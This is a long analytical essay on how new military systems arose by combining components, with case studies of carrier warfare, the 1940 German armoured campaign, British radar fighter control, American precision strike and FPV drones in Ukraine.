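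The carrier is better counted as part of two combined systems. The first was a strike force that could destroy a fleet at long range, which arrived in 1941 with Japan's First Air Fleet. It was decisive against battleships and other carriers, but its own carriers could be destroyed the same way if the enemy struck first. The second was a force that could also survive a mass air attack, which arrived in early 1944 with Task Force 58. It was decisive against an opponent who relied on land- or carrier-based aircraft to keep a fleet away.

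| Component | Wait for the strike force, 1941 (years) | Wait for the defended force, 1944 (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight deck and arresting gear | 15 | 18 |
| Launching many aircraft together | 13 | 16 |
| Aircraft with useful bombs and torpedoes | 4 | 7 |
| Refuelling large ships at sea | 2 | 5 |
| Air-search radar on ships | Not used | 4 |
| Radio and fighter direction | Not needed | 1 |
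| Combat information centre | Not needed | 1 |

The integration lag is two years for the strike force and one year for the defended force. The two-year figure compares the dates when the American parts were ready with the date when Japan fielded the combined force, because little on Japanese carrier development is available in English. Japan's last steps, including the decision to mass its carriers, came in 1941, so its lag was probably less than a year.

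Other writers give much longer times because they start counting earlier. Hundley says that the US Navy took almost three decades from its first experiments in 1910, and regards the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942 as the first dominated by the new way of fighting. The political scientist Stephen Rosen, as summarised in USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"*, counts 24 years from the General Board's study of 1919 to PAC-10 in 1943. Van Tol, who also treats the mature carrier as an independent strike force, dates its arrival to 1944.

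Dating the strike force and fighter direction separately also helps make sense of a disagreement about how the Navy learned. Van Tol and Mayer credit the games and exercises of the 1920s, while Jones credits the failures of 1942. In peacetime, the Navy learned most of what the strike force needed, because an exercise can time a launch or show whether a carrier reaches its target unseen. Exercises could not show whether fighter directors would cope with a hundred real attackers, and the Navy learned nearly all of its methods for directing fighters against such attacks during the war.

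The warning times also differ. Mustin described carriers as a strike force by 1917 at the latest, 24 years before Pearl Harbor, though no aircraft of his time could have done the job. Nobody seems to have described the defended force before the war. The closest is a remark in the 1937 pamphlet, seven years ahead, that bombers would get through without "some system" of advance warning. The pamphlet suggested a picket line of aircraft. Five months earlier, the Navy's research laboratory had tested a radar on a destroyer, but the work was secret and the pamphlet was probably written without knowledge of it.

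## Tanks and radar in 1940: the same equipment with different results

American carriers had radar for about three years before their crews could use it well against a large attack. But their radios and fighters also improved in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better methods. Two campaigns of 1940 allow a cleaner comparison. In May and June, Germany defeated France with tanks, radios and aircraft, all of which the French and their allies had too. That summer, Britain held off the German air force with the help of radar, which Germany also had. If the difference lay in how people organised and used the equipment, organisation and doctrine belong on the list of components.

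### The two armies in May 1940

Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian, published a 1995 history of the campaign that challenged most earlier accounts. The figures below are his, except those in the last row.

| | Germany | France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 2,439 | 4,204 |
| Fighters and bombers ready at the front | 2,589 | 1,453 |
| Grouping of tanks | All in ten armoured divisions | The French had three armoured and three mechanised divisions, and most of their other tanks were in battalions that supported infantry |

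About 60 percent of the German tanks were light models with only machine guns or a 20-millimetre gun. The best French tanks, the Somua and the Char B, had thicker armour and a 47-millimetre gun that could pierce any German tank. But in most French tanks one man in the turret had to command, load, aim and fire, while three men shared that work in the newer German ones. HistoryNet's 2006 review of Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* therefore goes too far in calling virtually all German armour "vastly inferior".

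The German lead in the air came mostly from concentration. *Germany's new form of war* says the Germans were barely superior, and only because they took the great risk of committing their whole air force to the opening assault. The French kept many aircraft in the rear. In his official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who commanded Britain's fighters, explains that he kept his Spitfires out of the fighting on the Continent until Dunkirk.

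Radio was the largest gap in equipment. Almost every German tank had at least a receiver, and commanders' tanks could also transmit, while most French tanks had no radio. According to HistoryNet, the German army had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators as the French. France could have built the sets and trained the operators, so the shortage reflected what its army thought tanks were for.

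### What tank, radio and dive bomber did together

The Germans put seven of their ten armoured divisions on a short stretch of front opposite the Ardennes, wooded hills that the French had defended lightly. Five of them served in what the US War Department's *The German Armored Army* calls an armoured groupment. This was a force of two or more armoured corps that operated almost like a separate army, and the French had no equivalent.

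General Heinz Guderian's corps reached the river Meuse at Sedan on the evening of 12 May and attacked across it the next day. Much of its artillery was still stuck on the forest roads, so bombers and dive bombers took its place, flying more than a thousand sorties against the French positions. They destroyed few guns, but they cut telephone lines and drove the gunners under cover. Infantry and engineers then crossed in rubber boats, and the tanks followed overnight on a pontoon bridge.

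Each part made up for a weakness in another. Tanks moved faster than the artillery that normally supported them, so aircraft took over its role. Radio let commanders near the front redirect moving tanks by voice. Tank crews could rarely talk to pilots, so air force liaison officers travelled with the divisions and passed back requests for air support. The dive bombers also needed control of the air. Dowding thought the Junkers 87 was the most efficient German bomber when fighters did not attack it and "nothing short of a death-trap" when they did.

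French commanders had tanks near Sedan but used them slowly. On the evening of 13 May the local division ordered a counter-attack with infantry and a tank battalion. The attack began the next morning, and German tanks reached the ridge first. Later that day one of the three French armoured divisions arrived to attack the bridgehead, but its corps commander spread it along about 20 kilometres of front to block roads. HistoryNet reports that German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days.

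According to *Blitzkrieg* in the New York Journal of Books, the British military historian Lloyd Clark argues that the French could have seriously disrupted or even stopped the advance several times if they had massed their tanks as the Germans did. Fighting in Belgium supports him. At Gembloux on 14 and 15 May, French infantry and artillery stopped two German armoured divisions that had air support. The French withdrew because the front had broken at Sedan. The German combination could lose to an army that was ready for it. French doctrine was partly to blame for the defeat, but so was the French plan, which had sent the best mobile units north into Belgium and the Netherlands.

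### Frieser's case against a planned blitzkrieg

This way of fighting is usually called *Blitzkrieg*, or "lightning war". Johnson (2018), in *An Army Caught in the Middle*, gives the traditional account. After the First World War, all the powers that had fought in it developed tanks, aircraft and radios, but only Germany combined them, because its officers were working on a specific problem, how to defeat France. In the United States, different branches controlled these technologies and did not want to combine them. The infantry wanted tanks to support infantry, and the airmen wanted to win wars by bombing industry. The last chief of cavalry, John Herr, put horses on trailers to make them more mobile.

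Frieser disputes that the Germans had any such plan. In his account, most German staff officers expected another long war of attrition, and the quick victory shocked them as much as it did the French. Germans hardly ever used the word "blitzkrieg" and gave it no precise meaning in doctrine. The government had no other strategy for defeating Britain and France, so it gambled on the attack through the Ardennes.

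The German high command's behaviour is good evidence for his view. Guderian turned west on 14 May, the day after the crossing, and pulled the rest of the army along behind him. The high command, with Hitler's backing, tried several times to slow the tanks, which is hard to explain if this was its own method, as an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare points out. It finally stopped them short of Dunkirk on 24 May. *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, a study by a US Army officer, Richardson, also concluded that the campaign was no major breakthrough in operational art, the skill of planning battles so that together they win a campaign.

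Frieser's critics reply that an army cannot improvise with tools it has not prepared. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West, 1940* points out that Guderian had deliberately ordered radios for German tanks. HistoryNet's reviewer, who admires the book, says Frieser's account of a fast, daring campaign that confused whatever it did not destroy "kind of sounds like blitzkrieg to me".

Much of this dispute concerns scale. The German army had planned the combination inside the armoured division, formed the first of these divisions in 1935 and tried them out in Poland in 1939. Its officers were also used to receiving an aim and choosing the method themselves, a habit that HistoryNet traces to Helmuth von Moltke in the nineteenth century. But the army had not agreed on sending the armoured divisions to the sea alone, days ahead of the infantry.

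Johnson's claim therefore holds for the division but not for the campaign. The components were in German service by 1937, when the Junkers 87 reached its squadrons, about two years before Germany used them together in Poland. But the Germans learned what the combined system could do to France only by using it. This makes doctrine awkward to count as a component, since some of it was decades old and some did not exist until Guderian ignored his instructions.

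### The British chain from radar to fighter

Britain's air defence is an easier case because its organisers could test the methods in peacetime. Dowding's despatch describes how a report of an approaching raid became an order to a pilot:

1. Large radar stations about 30 miles apart along the coast detected aircraft over the sea. Their average effective range was about 80 miles, but they missed anything flying below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles covered that gap.
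2. Operators telephoned every position to the *filter room* at Fighter Command's headquarters, north-west of London. Neighbouring stations often reported the same raid in different places, so the staff merged the reports into one track. They also had to separate British aircraft from German ones, which Dowding called their hardest and most important task.
3. The filter room passed each track by telephone to the map tables of the command, its groups and their sectors at the same moment.
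4. Once a raid crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed it by eye and ear. Their reports went through their own centres to the groups and sectors.
5. A group commander, responsible for a large region, chose which sector should meet the raid and with how many fighters. The sector commander chose the squadrons.
6. Selected fighters sent out an automatic radio signal for 15 seconds in every minute. Two or three ground stations took bearings on it, so the sector table showed the fighters as well as the enemy.
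7. The sector controller spoke to the pilots by radio in a simple code. "Vector 230" meant fly on a course of 230 degrees. He directed them until they could see the enemy for themselves.

The arrangement had to be fast. A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covered 80 miles in about 19 minutes. Pilots at "readiness" had five minutes to take off, and a squadron needed roughly ten more to climb to 20,000 feet. If the target was on the coast, that left about four minutes for everything else. Reports came a minute apart, and a bomber moved about four miles in that time. The staff marked positions with counters in three colours, one for each five-minute period, and removed them after 15 minutes so that nobody acted on old information.

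Dowding admits that the system's estimates of aircraft numbers were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred percent. DeGering writes in *Radar Contact* that on 15 August 1940 northern radar operators expected about 30 aircraft and the fighters met more than 100. The fighters still arrived in the right place, and every other squadron in the region could follow them.

### The Biggin Hill trials

Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, saw in 1936 that detecting a bomber would achieve little unless someone could guide a fighter to it. He asked the Air Ministry how long an interception would take if controllers learned a bomber's rough position ten minutes before it reached the coast. The ministry gave him aircraft and the fighter station at Biggin Hill, south-east of London, where trials began on 5 August.

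Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* reports that the bombers at first flew a straight course from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers were then free to change course, the controllers had to keep calculating new courses, and some interceptions failed. Officers had asked for a machine to do the arithmetic but decided that a practised eye worked better.

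Tizard supplied a rule that a controller could apply by eye. Draw a line from the fighter to the bomber, and measure the angle θ between that line and the bomber's course. Then send the fighter off at the same angle on the same side of the line. If both fly at the same speed v, their paths form two equal sides of a triangle and they reach its tip together. With a distance d between them at the start, the time is:

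t = d / (2v cos θ)

Two aircraft 40 miles apart, each flying at 240 miles an hour and at 60 degrees to the line between them, would meet after ten minutes. A faster fighter arrives early and waits for the bomber. The rule fails if the angle is 90 degrees or more, because the bomber is not getting closer.

By April 1937 the controllers could bring fighters within three miles of the bomber in 85 percent of 20 trials, even when it changed height, speed and course. Radar had not yet been available for the trials, so the RAF worked out how to use its information before having any. Campbell argues that her father, Sholto Douglas, deserves more credit than he has received, because he arranged the trials at the Air Ministry while Dowding complained about being left out. Her account favours her father, but the dates and results do not depend on it.

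A scientific group at Bawdsey, the radar research station on the Suffolk coast, developed the filter room with the RAF in 1937, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. The RAF moved it to Fighter Command in the weeks after the Munich crisis, and it took over there on 8 November 1938. Other parts were older. *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) traces the handling of reports back to the First World War, when London's defenders followed German bombers on a central map table.

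The radar chain began a constant watch in April 1939, which makes 1939 a reasonable arrival date.

| Component | First demonstration | Ready date | Wait to 1939 (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map tables and control rooms | 1917 | 1918 | 21 |
| Observer Corps | 1925 | 1925 | 14 |
| Radar stations | 1935 | 1937 | 2 |
| Method of guiding fighters | 1936 | 1937 | 2 |
| Fast single-wing fighters | 1935 | 1938 | 1 |
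| Filter room | 1937 | 1938 | 1 |

The integration lag was about a year. The filter room qualifies as a component just as a rocket does, because it had its own developers and trials and could have failed even if the radar worked.

### Good radar without a system

German radar sets were better than the British coastal stations in some respects. The Freya early-warning set was mobile and could turn to face any direction, while the British stations used fixed towers up to 350 feet high. The smaller Würzburg was precise enough to aim anti-aircraft guns.

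On 18 December 1939 a Freya radar detected 22 British bombers about 70 miles out, heading for the German naval base at Wilhelmshaven. The lieutenant in charge telephoned a fighter station, where the duty officer suggested that he was plotting seagulls. A report from a naval radar was also slow to get through. The fighters caught the bombers as they were leaving and shot down about half of them, so the warning still helped, but no filter room or controller had used it to guide an interception.

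The Germans did not recognise the British system either. According to DeGering, they sent the airship Graf Zeppelin along the English coast in May 1939 to listen for signals from the radar towers, but it picked up only static. In 1940, German listeners heard British controllers directing pilots into battle over England and assumed that the controllers were running each squadron locally. Adolf Galland, a leading German fighter pilot, later said that radar and fighter control had come as a bitter surprise and that the Germans "had nothing of the kind."

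One weakness of this comparison is that Germany expected to attack, so it had less reason than Britain to build a national air defence. It began a similar system for night defence in July 1940, soon after British bombers started coming regularly. Germany's case shows that a country can own good radar and get little from it, but not that German officers tried to find a method and failed. Britain also had other advantages, since German fighters could stay over London for only a few minutes and a British pilot who parachuted out over Kent could be flying again the same day.

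### Biddle: how forces are used

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that armies win mainly because of *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics they use in combat. Since about 1900, he writes, firepower has been so deadly that troops who stay exposed will die. By 1918 the best armies had found an answer, which Biddle calls the *modern system*. Attackers use cover, spread out and move in small groups while other weapons force the defenders to take cover. Defenders also hide, arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves to meet a breakthrough.

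Biddle argues that technology still matters, but that better weapons do most of their damage to armies that have not mastered the modern system. New technology therefore widens the gap between armies that use the system and armies that do not. In his statistical tests, the usual measures of a country's strength, such as the size of its economy or army, predicted the winners of wars only a little better than a coin toss.

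He also picked battles that should be hard to explain with his theory, including the 1991 Gulf War. In March 1918, when people thought defence was stronger than attack, the German army had few tanks and no great advantage in numbers. It still broke through the British line, which had too many men near the front and too little depth. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen, in Operation Goodwood, with over a thousand tanks and control of the air. The Germans defended in depth, and the attack stalled after a few miles.

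France in 1940 fits the theory well. The line at Sedan was thin, with few reserves behind it, while the French infantry at Gembloux had better positions and won their fight. Like Frieser, the theory treats the German attack as an extension of the methods of 1918. Its main weakness is that an outsider can rarely tell how well an army has mastered the modern system until it fights, and by then the result may bias the judgement. Biddle meant the theory for large land battles, so it does not cover air defence, although the filter room supports his general point.

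### Gray: politics and strategy

In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006), the British-American strategist Colin Gray argues that writers on military revolutions focus too much on armies. He lists six contexts that shape war: political, strategic, social-cultural, economic, technological and geographical. He puts politics first because he thinks only politics gives war its meaning. He accepts that revolutions happen, but holds that each one prompts a search for countermeasures, which eventually succeed.

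Germany's victory in France left Britain in the war, and Germany's strategic position was still so poor that Frieser dates its defeat to the invasion of Poland in September 1939. The Soviet army countered the German tanks at Kursk in 1943 with several deep belts of defences.

Dowding's despatch also supports Gray. Between 8 and 18 May 1940 Britain lost 250 Hurricanes, the fighter that made up most of Dowding's force, and the French were asking for more. Dowding argued against sending them, and the War Cabinet agreed to send no more except to cover the final evacuation. He thought this decision was one of the great turning points of the war. If the ministers had decided otherwise, his control system would have had far fewer aircraft to direct. He also had the geographical advantage of the Channel.

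Gray's six contexts explain well why the German success did not last, but they explain much less about why the French line gave way in two days at Sedan and held at Gembloux, where the politics were the same. The contexts also cover almost everything, so it is hard to imagine a result that would count against his argument.

### What technology still decided

The obvious reply to Biddle and Gray is that a method needs equipment that can carry it out. In the 1930s the British tried to hear approaching bombers with large concrete reflectors, which often picked them up only five miles away. A filter room could have done little with such short warning. Dowding wrote that radar's warnings "could have been obtained by no other means".

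Tanks had the same difficulty at Cambrai in November 1917, when the British attacked with nearly 500 tanks and many aircraft and tried to link them by wireless. They broke the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours. Krepinevich says the British had not planned for so fast a breakthrough, which is a failure of method, but he also blames the equipment. Tanks broke down, aircraft carried few bombs, and wireless sets were unreliable and hard to move. Better doctrine would have won more ground, but probably not a campaign.

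Biddle's own example from 1918 supports the same conclusion. The German infantry advanced about 40 miles in two weeks and then stopped, exhausted and far ahead of its guns and supplies. In 1940 an army using many of the same methods, now with engines and radios, covered the 140 miles from Sedan to the coast in a week, about seven times as fast, and the French command could not keep up. The methods got the Germans through the line in both years, but the Germans could move quickly enough to surround the armies behind it only in 1940.

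Night bombing tested the British system in the autumn of 1940. Fighter Command had the same controllers, telephones and map tables as in August, but its radar could not guide a fighter close enough for the pilot to see a bomber in the dark. Solving this took new equipment rather than better organisation. A rotating radar that showed the controller a map-like picture and a small radar carried in the fighter began to work well together in 1941.

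## Precision strike and cheap drones, 1972 to 2026

Dowding's controllers could bring a fighter within sight of a bomber, but the pilot still had to shoot it down, and most of his bullets missed. From the late 1960s, American engineers built bombs that steered themselves. Over the next three decades, the armed forces connected these bombs to sensors and control rooms that could find a target and pass on its position before the target moved.

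Soviet officers called this combination a *reconnaissance-strike complex*. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) lists three elements: precision munitions, sensors that watch a wide area, and automated command and control that lets the force respond almost at once. An armoured column driving at 20 kilometres an hour travels ten kilometres in half an hour, so even a perfectly accurate missile will miss it if aimed at the position in a half-hour-old report. Radar that detects the column is of little use if the only weapons in range need hundreds of shots to hit it.

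Watts therefore classifies a strike by whether it needed such a network, not by how far the weapon flew. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, an F-117 stealth aircraft hit a Baghdad telephone exchange with one laser-guided bomb. Watts counts this as the older kind of strike because planners had picked the building in advance, much as they did with targets in the Second World War. A missile fired from a Reaper drone over Pakistan travels only a few kilometres, but he counts it as reconnaissance-strike because the drone's crew operates from Nevada through satellites.

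### From Vietnam to Assault Breaker

A laser-guided bomb steers towards the spot where an airman is shining a laser. Between February 1972 and February 1973 the US Air Force used nearly 10,500 of them in South-East Asia. Over 5,100 hit the target directly, and of another 4,000, half landed within 25 feet. The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of attacks since 1965, fell in a single raid in May 1972. But crews had to see the target themselves, usually by looking through the gun sight during a dive, so the bombs were of little use against targets nobody had found.

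In 1975 a Pentagon planning study argued that conventional weapons with a "near zero miss" could replace nuclear ones in many circumstances. This mattered most in Germany, where NATO expected to need nuclear weapons early in a war because the Soviet army was so much larger. Soviet commanders planned to attack in waves, or echelons, and to keep the later waves far behind the front until the first had opened a gap.

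In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Assault Breaker to hit those later waves. An aircraft with a radar called Pave Mover would pick out moving vehicles, and missiles with a range of 100 or 120 kilometres would carry small guided bombs to them within minutes. By December 1982, trials in New Mexico had shown that the idea could work. The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as a single weapon, but the radar led to an aircraft called JSTARS and one of the missiles led to the Army's ATACMS.

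### What Ogarkov and his colleagues wrote

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977. Adamsky's chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* (2010) traces two discussions among Ogarkov's officers. The first began in the mid-1970s and was about how electronics, lasers and computers would change warfare in general. The second began in the late 1970s and was about how to respond to the new American weapons.

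The officers concluded that the century's third military revolution had begun. The first had come with motor vehicles and aircraft, and the second with nuclear missiles. They expected conventional forces to strike ten times deeper than in the Second World War, and each precision weapon to have a 60 to 90 percent chance of destroying its target. At those odds an army could destroy 1,000 vehicles with roughly 1,100 to 1,700 shots. In May 1984 Ogarkov wrote in the army newspaper that new non-nuclear weapons would increase destructive power "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring it closer to that of weapons of mass destruction.

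In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, told an audience in Washington that armies of the future would find, track and target an enemy almost instantly through data links and computers. Soviet writers later went further by asking how an army would have to reorganise to use such equipment. They had an advantage because Soviet theorists of the 1930s had already worked out a doctrine for attacking the whole depth of an enemy's forces at once, and Ogarkov revived it for the new weapons.

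In the Zapad-83 exercise, the Soviet officers also practised fighting a war in which both sides had precision weapons. This included learning to command their own reconnaissance-strike complexes. The exercise resembled the Biggin Hill trials, in which the RAF worked out how to use radar before it had any.

Each side credited the other with the idea. A Soviet military dictionary labelled "reconnaissance-strike complex" a foreign term, while American specialists treated it as purely Soviet. According to Adamsky's American sources, Soviet analysts who watched the Assault Breaker trials gave the US military far more credit than it deserved.

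### Why the Soviet Union could not build it

Adamsky blames politics and money. Ogarkov quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the invasion of Afghanistan, control of the General Staff and procurement, and his proposed reforms had little support in the Kremlin. The leadership removed him in September 1984. From 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted to cut military spending, and civilian advisers argued that the country needed only enough forces to defend itself.

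*Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) examines Ogarkov's writings from 1977 to 1985 and finds no evidence that Soviet commanders disagreed about the need for new technology, although many people thought he had lost his post for demanding it. Ustinov himself wrote that modern war required weapons still in development as well as those already available. Both accounts may be right, since people who agree that a weapon matters can still disagree about who should pay for it. FitzGerald also relied on published writing, where a fight over the budget was unlikely to appear.

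The economy was probably the larger obstacle. Ogarkov admitted in the mid-1980s that there were too few of the new weapons to change how the army fought. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him in 1983 that American children played with computers while his own ministry did not have one in every office. Ogarkov might have won more money had he been more popular, but the country would still have lacked the electronics industry he needed. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces linked reconnaissance, command and firepower in a few local operations but never across the country, though a guerrilla war was also poorly suited to the attempt.

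The Soviet army had the doctrine but not the hardware, the reverse of the French army's position in 1940. Its forecasters had overestimated Soviet industry, assuming that both sides would receive the weapons at about the same rate and that the side with the better concept would therefore win.

### Andrew Marshall's office takes up the idea

Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American forces with those of rivals. In his foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002), he recalled that his staff noticed the Soviet writings in the mid to late 1970s. He wrote that the United States was laying the groundwork, but Soviet theorists were the ones thinking about the consequences. His office concluded that investing further in these weapons would be useful because it would worry the Soviets more.

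In *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky finds that the Pentagon took almost a decade to accept that warfare was changing in the way the Soviets said. Marshall began discussing the question in December 1990 with Krepinevich, then an Army officer on his staff. After the Gulf War, he asked Krepinevich to assess whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich circulated his assessment in July 1992, and it was published ten years later.

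Krepinevich agreed with the Soviet theorists that a revolution was under way but thought it had barely begun. He compared 1992 to the early 1920s, when armies had tanks and aircraft but had not yet combined them. He found few written concepts for using the new systems, and thought most of the remaining problems were in integration and organisation and required few new inventions. Marshall's office later replaced "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs" because people kept taking the older term to mean technology alone.

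Marshall had used many panels of experts so that they would come to share a vocabulary, which helps explain why the idea spread so quickly through the Pentagon but also makes their consensus weaker evidence than it looks. Metz and Kievit (1995), in *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, written at the US Army War College, complained that the literature had concentrated on definitions and offered few choices. They gave arguments both for and against rushing ahead. The arguments against were that the new methods might not work against the most likely or most dangerous enemies, and that pursuing them would encourage opponents to look for countermeasures.

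### The Gulf War of 1991

The war seemed to prove the Soviet forecasters right. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then drove them out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground attack. Fewer than one coalition soldier in 3,000 died in the fighting.

Guided weapons made up a small part of the bombing. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, compares the war with the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The shares come from CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), and the counts in the last two columns follow from them:

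| Air campaign | Munitions used | Share guided | Guided | Unguided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1991 | Over 230,000 | 8% | About 18,000 | About 212,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Under 28,000 | 65% | About 18,000 | About 10,000 |

American-led air forces used about the same number of guided weapons in both wars. The guided share rose because they dropped about 95 percent fewer unguided bombs in the second.

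A Pentagon advisory panel estimated after the 1991 war that a guided munition was 12 to 20 times as effective as an unguided one at destroying targets. If that ratio held across the whole campaign, the 8 percent of munitions that were guided destroyed between 51 and 63 percent of the targets. The ratio cannot have held exactly, because pilots saved guided bombs for targets that suited them.

The coalition still struggled to find Iraq's mobile missile launchers, which were firing Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Its aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties searching for them, but the official postwar air power survey could not confirm that any had been destroyed. Two JSTARS prototypes tracked columns of vehicles well but had more difficulty with launchers that hid and moved at night. Krepinevich thought the reconnaissance-strike complex "may have made its first appearance" in the Gulf,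 but noted that the United States had taken nearly six months to connect its systems and even then had used only a fraction of their potential.

Tomes (2004), in *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, disputes the common impression that these capabilities appeared suddenly. He quotes Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the military engineered and bought the important systems between the late 1970s and the late 1980s.

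### Biddle on the Iraqi army's mistakes

Stephen Biddle thinks that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. His 1996 article "Victory Misunderstood" argues that technology alone cannot explain the low losses. Hundreds of Iraqi armoured vehicles survived the bombing and fired back. The US Marines had many older tanks and lightly armoured vehicles, yet their losses were also very low.

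Biddle argues that the Iraqis' mistakes left them vulnerable to the new equipment. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop a modern shell and made the position easy to see. They often posted no one far enough forward to give warning, so crews were caught outside their vehicles. Their counter-attacks were slow and badly coordinated.

Biddle tested this with computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed most of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade on 26 February 1991 and lost one vehicle to enemy fire. In the simulations, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis dug in properly and posted warning troops. They also rose sharply if the Americans lost their air support or the thermal sights that let them see through blowing sand. He concluded that the result required both superior technology and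 Iraqi errors.

This is a strong argument about the size of the victory but a weaker one about who would have won, since the coalition would very probably have retaken Kuwait from a better army, with heavier losses. The results of a simulation also depend on its rules, as they did in the Navy's war games. But Krepinevich, who believed in the revolution, similarly wrote that Iraq could have taken many simple steps to reduce the American advantages. CSBA researchers were still making a similar point in 2010, when they noted that the United States had used guided weapons only against much weaker opponents, mostly to do familiar things more efficiently.

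### When precision strike arrived

By 2003 American forces had combined aircraft that could watch vehicles across a wide area with bombs that worked through cloud and sand, and crews could attack a new target within minutes. The dates in the table are approximate, and most are the year the equipment entered service or first worked in war.

| Component | First demonstration | Ready date | Wait to 2003 (years) |
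| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser-guided bombs | 1968 | 1972 | 31 |
| Stealth aircraft | 1977 | 1983 | 20 |
| Satellite navigation | 1978 | 1995 | 8 |
| Radar aircraft that track vehicles | 1982 | 1997 | 6 |
| Satellite-guided bombs | 1993 | 1999 | 4 |
| Links that pass on a target within minutes | 1982 | 2001 | 2 |

Measured to 2003, the integration lag is two years, although the laser-guided bomb was already in use in 1972, 31 years earlier. The warning time is about 20 years if counted from the Soviet articles of 1983 and 1984, or 34 if counted from Westmoreland's speech. Krepinevich wrote in 1994 that the new era might arrive within 10 or 15 years or might take several decades, and by this measure it took nine years.

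The 1991 Gulf War is better seen as the arrival of accurate bombing against targets whose position planners already knew than as the arrival of the full system. Dating the full system to 1991 would make the waits much shorter, but it would also mean that the system arrived before half its parts were ready. Accurate bombing was decisive in 1991 against an army in the open desert without an effective air force. The full system was decisive against the same kind of opponent in 2003, when Iraqi armour had little chance to move unseen. It did not decide the guerrilla wars that followed in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the hard problem was telling who the enemy was.

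Many American observers in the 1990s expected other countries to copy the system quickly. But Watts found in 2013 that the United States still had a virtual monopoly on long-range precision strike, and that China was the most likely country to catch up. CSBA expected shorter-range weapons to spread sooner. In 2010 it noted that several countries were already selling guided rockets, shells and mortar rounds, and predicted that groups such as Hezbollah would eventually get them. Hezbollah had fired about 4,000 rockets at Israel in 2006, nearly all unguided and mostly aimed at whole cities.

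### A toy with a grenade

CSBA was right about who would get precision weapons but expected a different weapon. The cheap precision weapon that changed land warfare, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, came from hobby shops. Its pilot wears goggles showing video from a camera on the nose of a small four-propeller aircraft, and flies it into the target. Motion sensors measure the drone's tilt many times a second, and a small computer adjusts each motor's speed to keep it steady. A battery powers the motors, and a digital radio link carries the pilot's commands. The explosive is often the warhead of an RPG-7, a shoulder-fired anti-tank weapon that the Soviet army adopted in 1961.

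The grenade and the drone make up for each other's weaknesses. A soldier with an RPG has to get within a few hundred metres of a tank, and usually has to hit it where the armour is thick. A drone alone can only observe, but it can carry the RPG's warhead ten kilometres or more and strike the engine deck or an open hatch.

Larger drones usually find the targets. They circle over the front and send video to a command post, which passes the target's position to an FPV crew, often within minutes. This is the reconnaissance-strike complex again, with parts an infantry company can afford. Most FPV drones cost several hundred dollars.

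| Component | Ready date | Wait to 2023 (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armour-piercing grenade | 1961 | 62 |
| Light batteries and small electric motors | About 2008 | 15 |
| Cheap motion sensors | About 2010 | 13 |
| Flight-control software | About 2013 | 10 |
| Small cameras, goggles and digital control radio | About 2015 | 8 |
| Units and workshops that train pilots and supply drones | 2022 | 1 |

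The dates for the consumer parts are rough estimates of when hobbyists could buy reliable ones cheaply. Phone makers had driven down the price of sensors and cameras, and drone racing, which became an organised sport around 2015, produced pilots as well as equipment. The Islamic State group was dropping grenades from small drones over Mosul by early 2017. Ukrainian volunteers began flying FPV drones into Russian vehicles in 2022. Both armies were using them in large numbers in 2023, so this section uses that year as the arrival date.

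### Production and casualties in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought about 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Officials later spoke of seven million drones or more for 2026. Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. These figures come from governments at war, and some describe plans or factory capacity rather than deliveries. They also cover different kinds of drone, so the two countries' totals can't be compared directly.

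In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian drones had made about 820,000 video-confirmed hits in 2025 and accounted for more than 80 percent of enemy targets destroyed. A year earlier, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that small drones were responsible for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems.

The true share is hard to establish. Unlike shells, drones film their own attacks, so counts based on video favour them. Ukraine also rewards filmed hits with points that units can exchange for equipment, which gives crews a reason to record everything. A shortage of shells also raises the drones' share without making them more effective. Even so, both estimates suggest that drones now do more damage than artillery, which caused most of the casualties at the start of the war.

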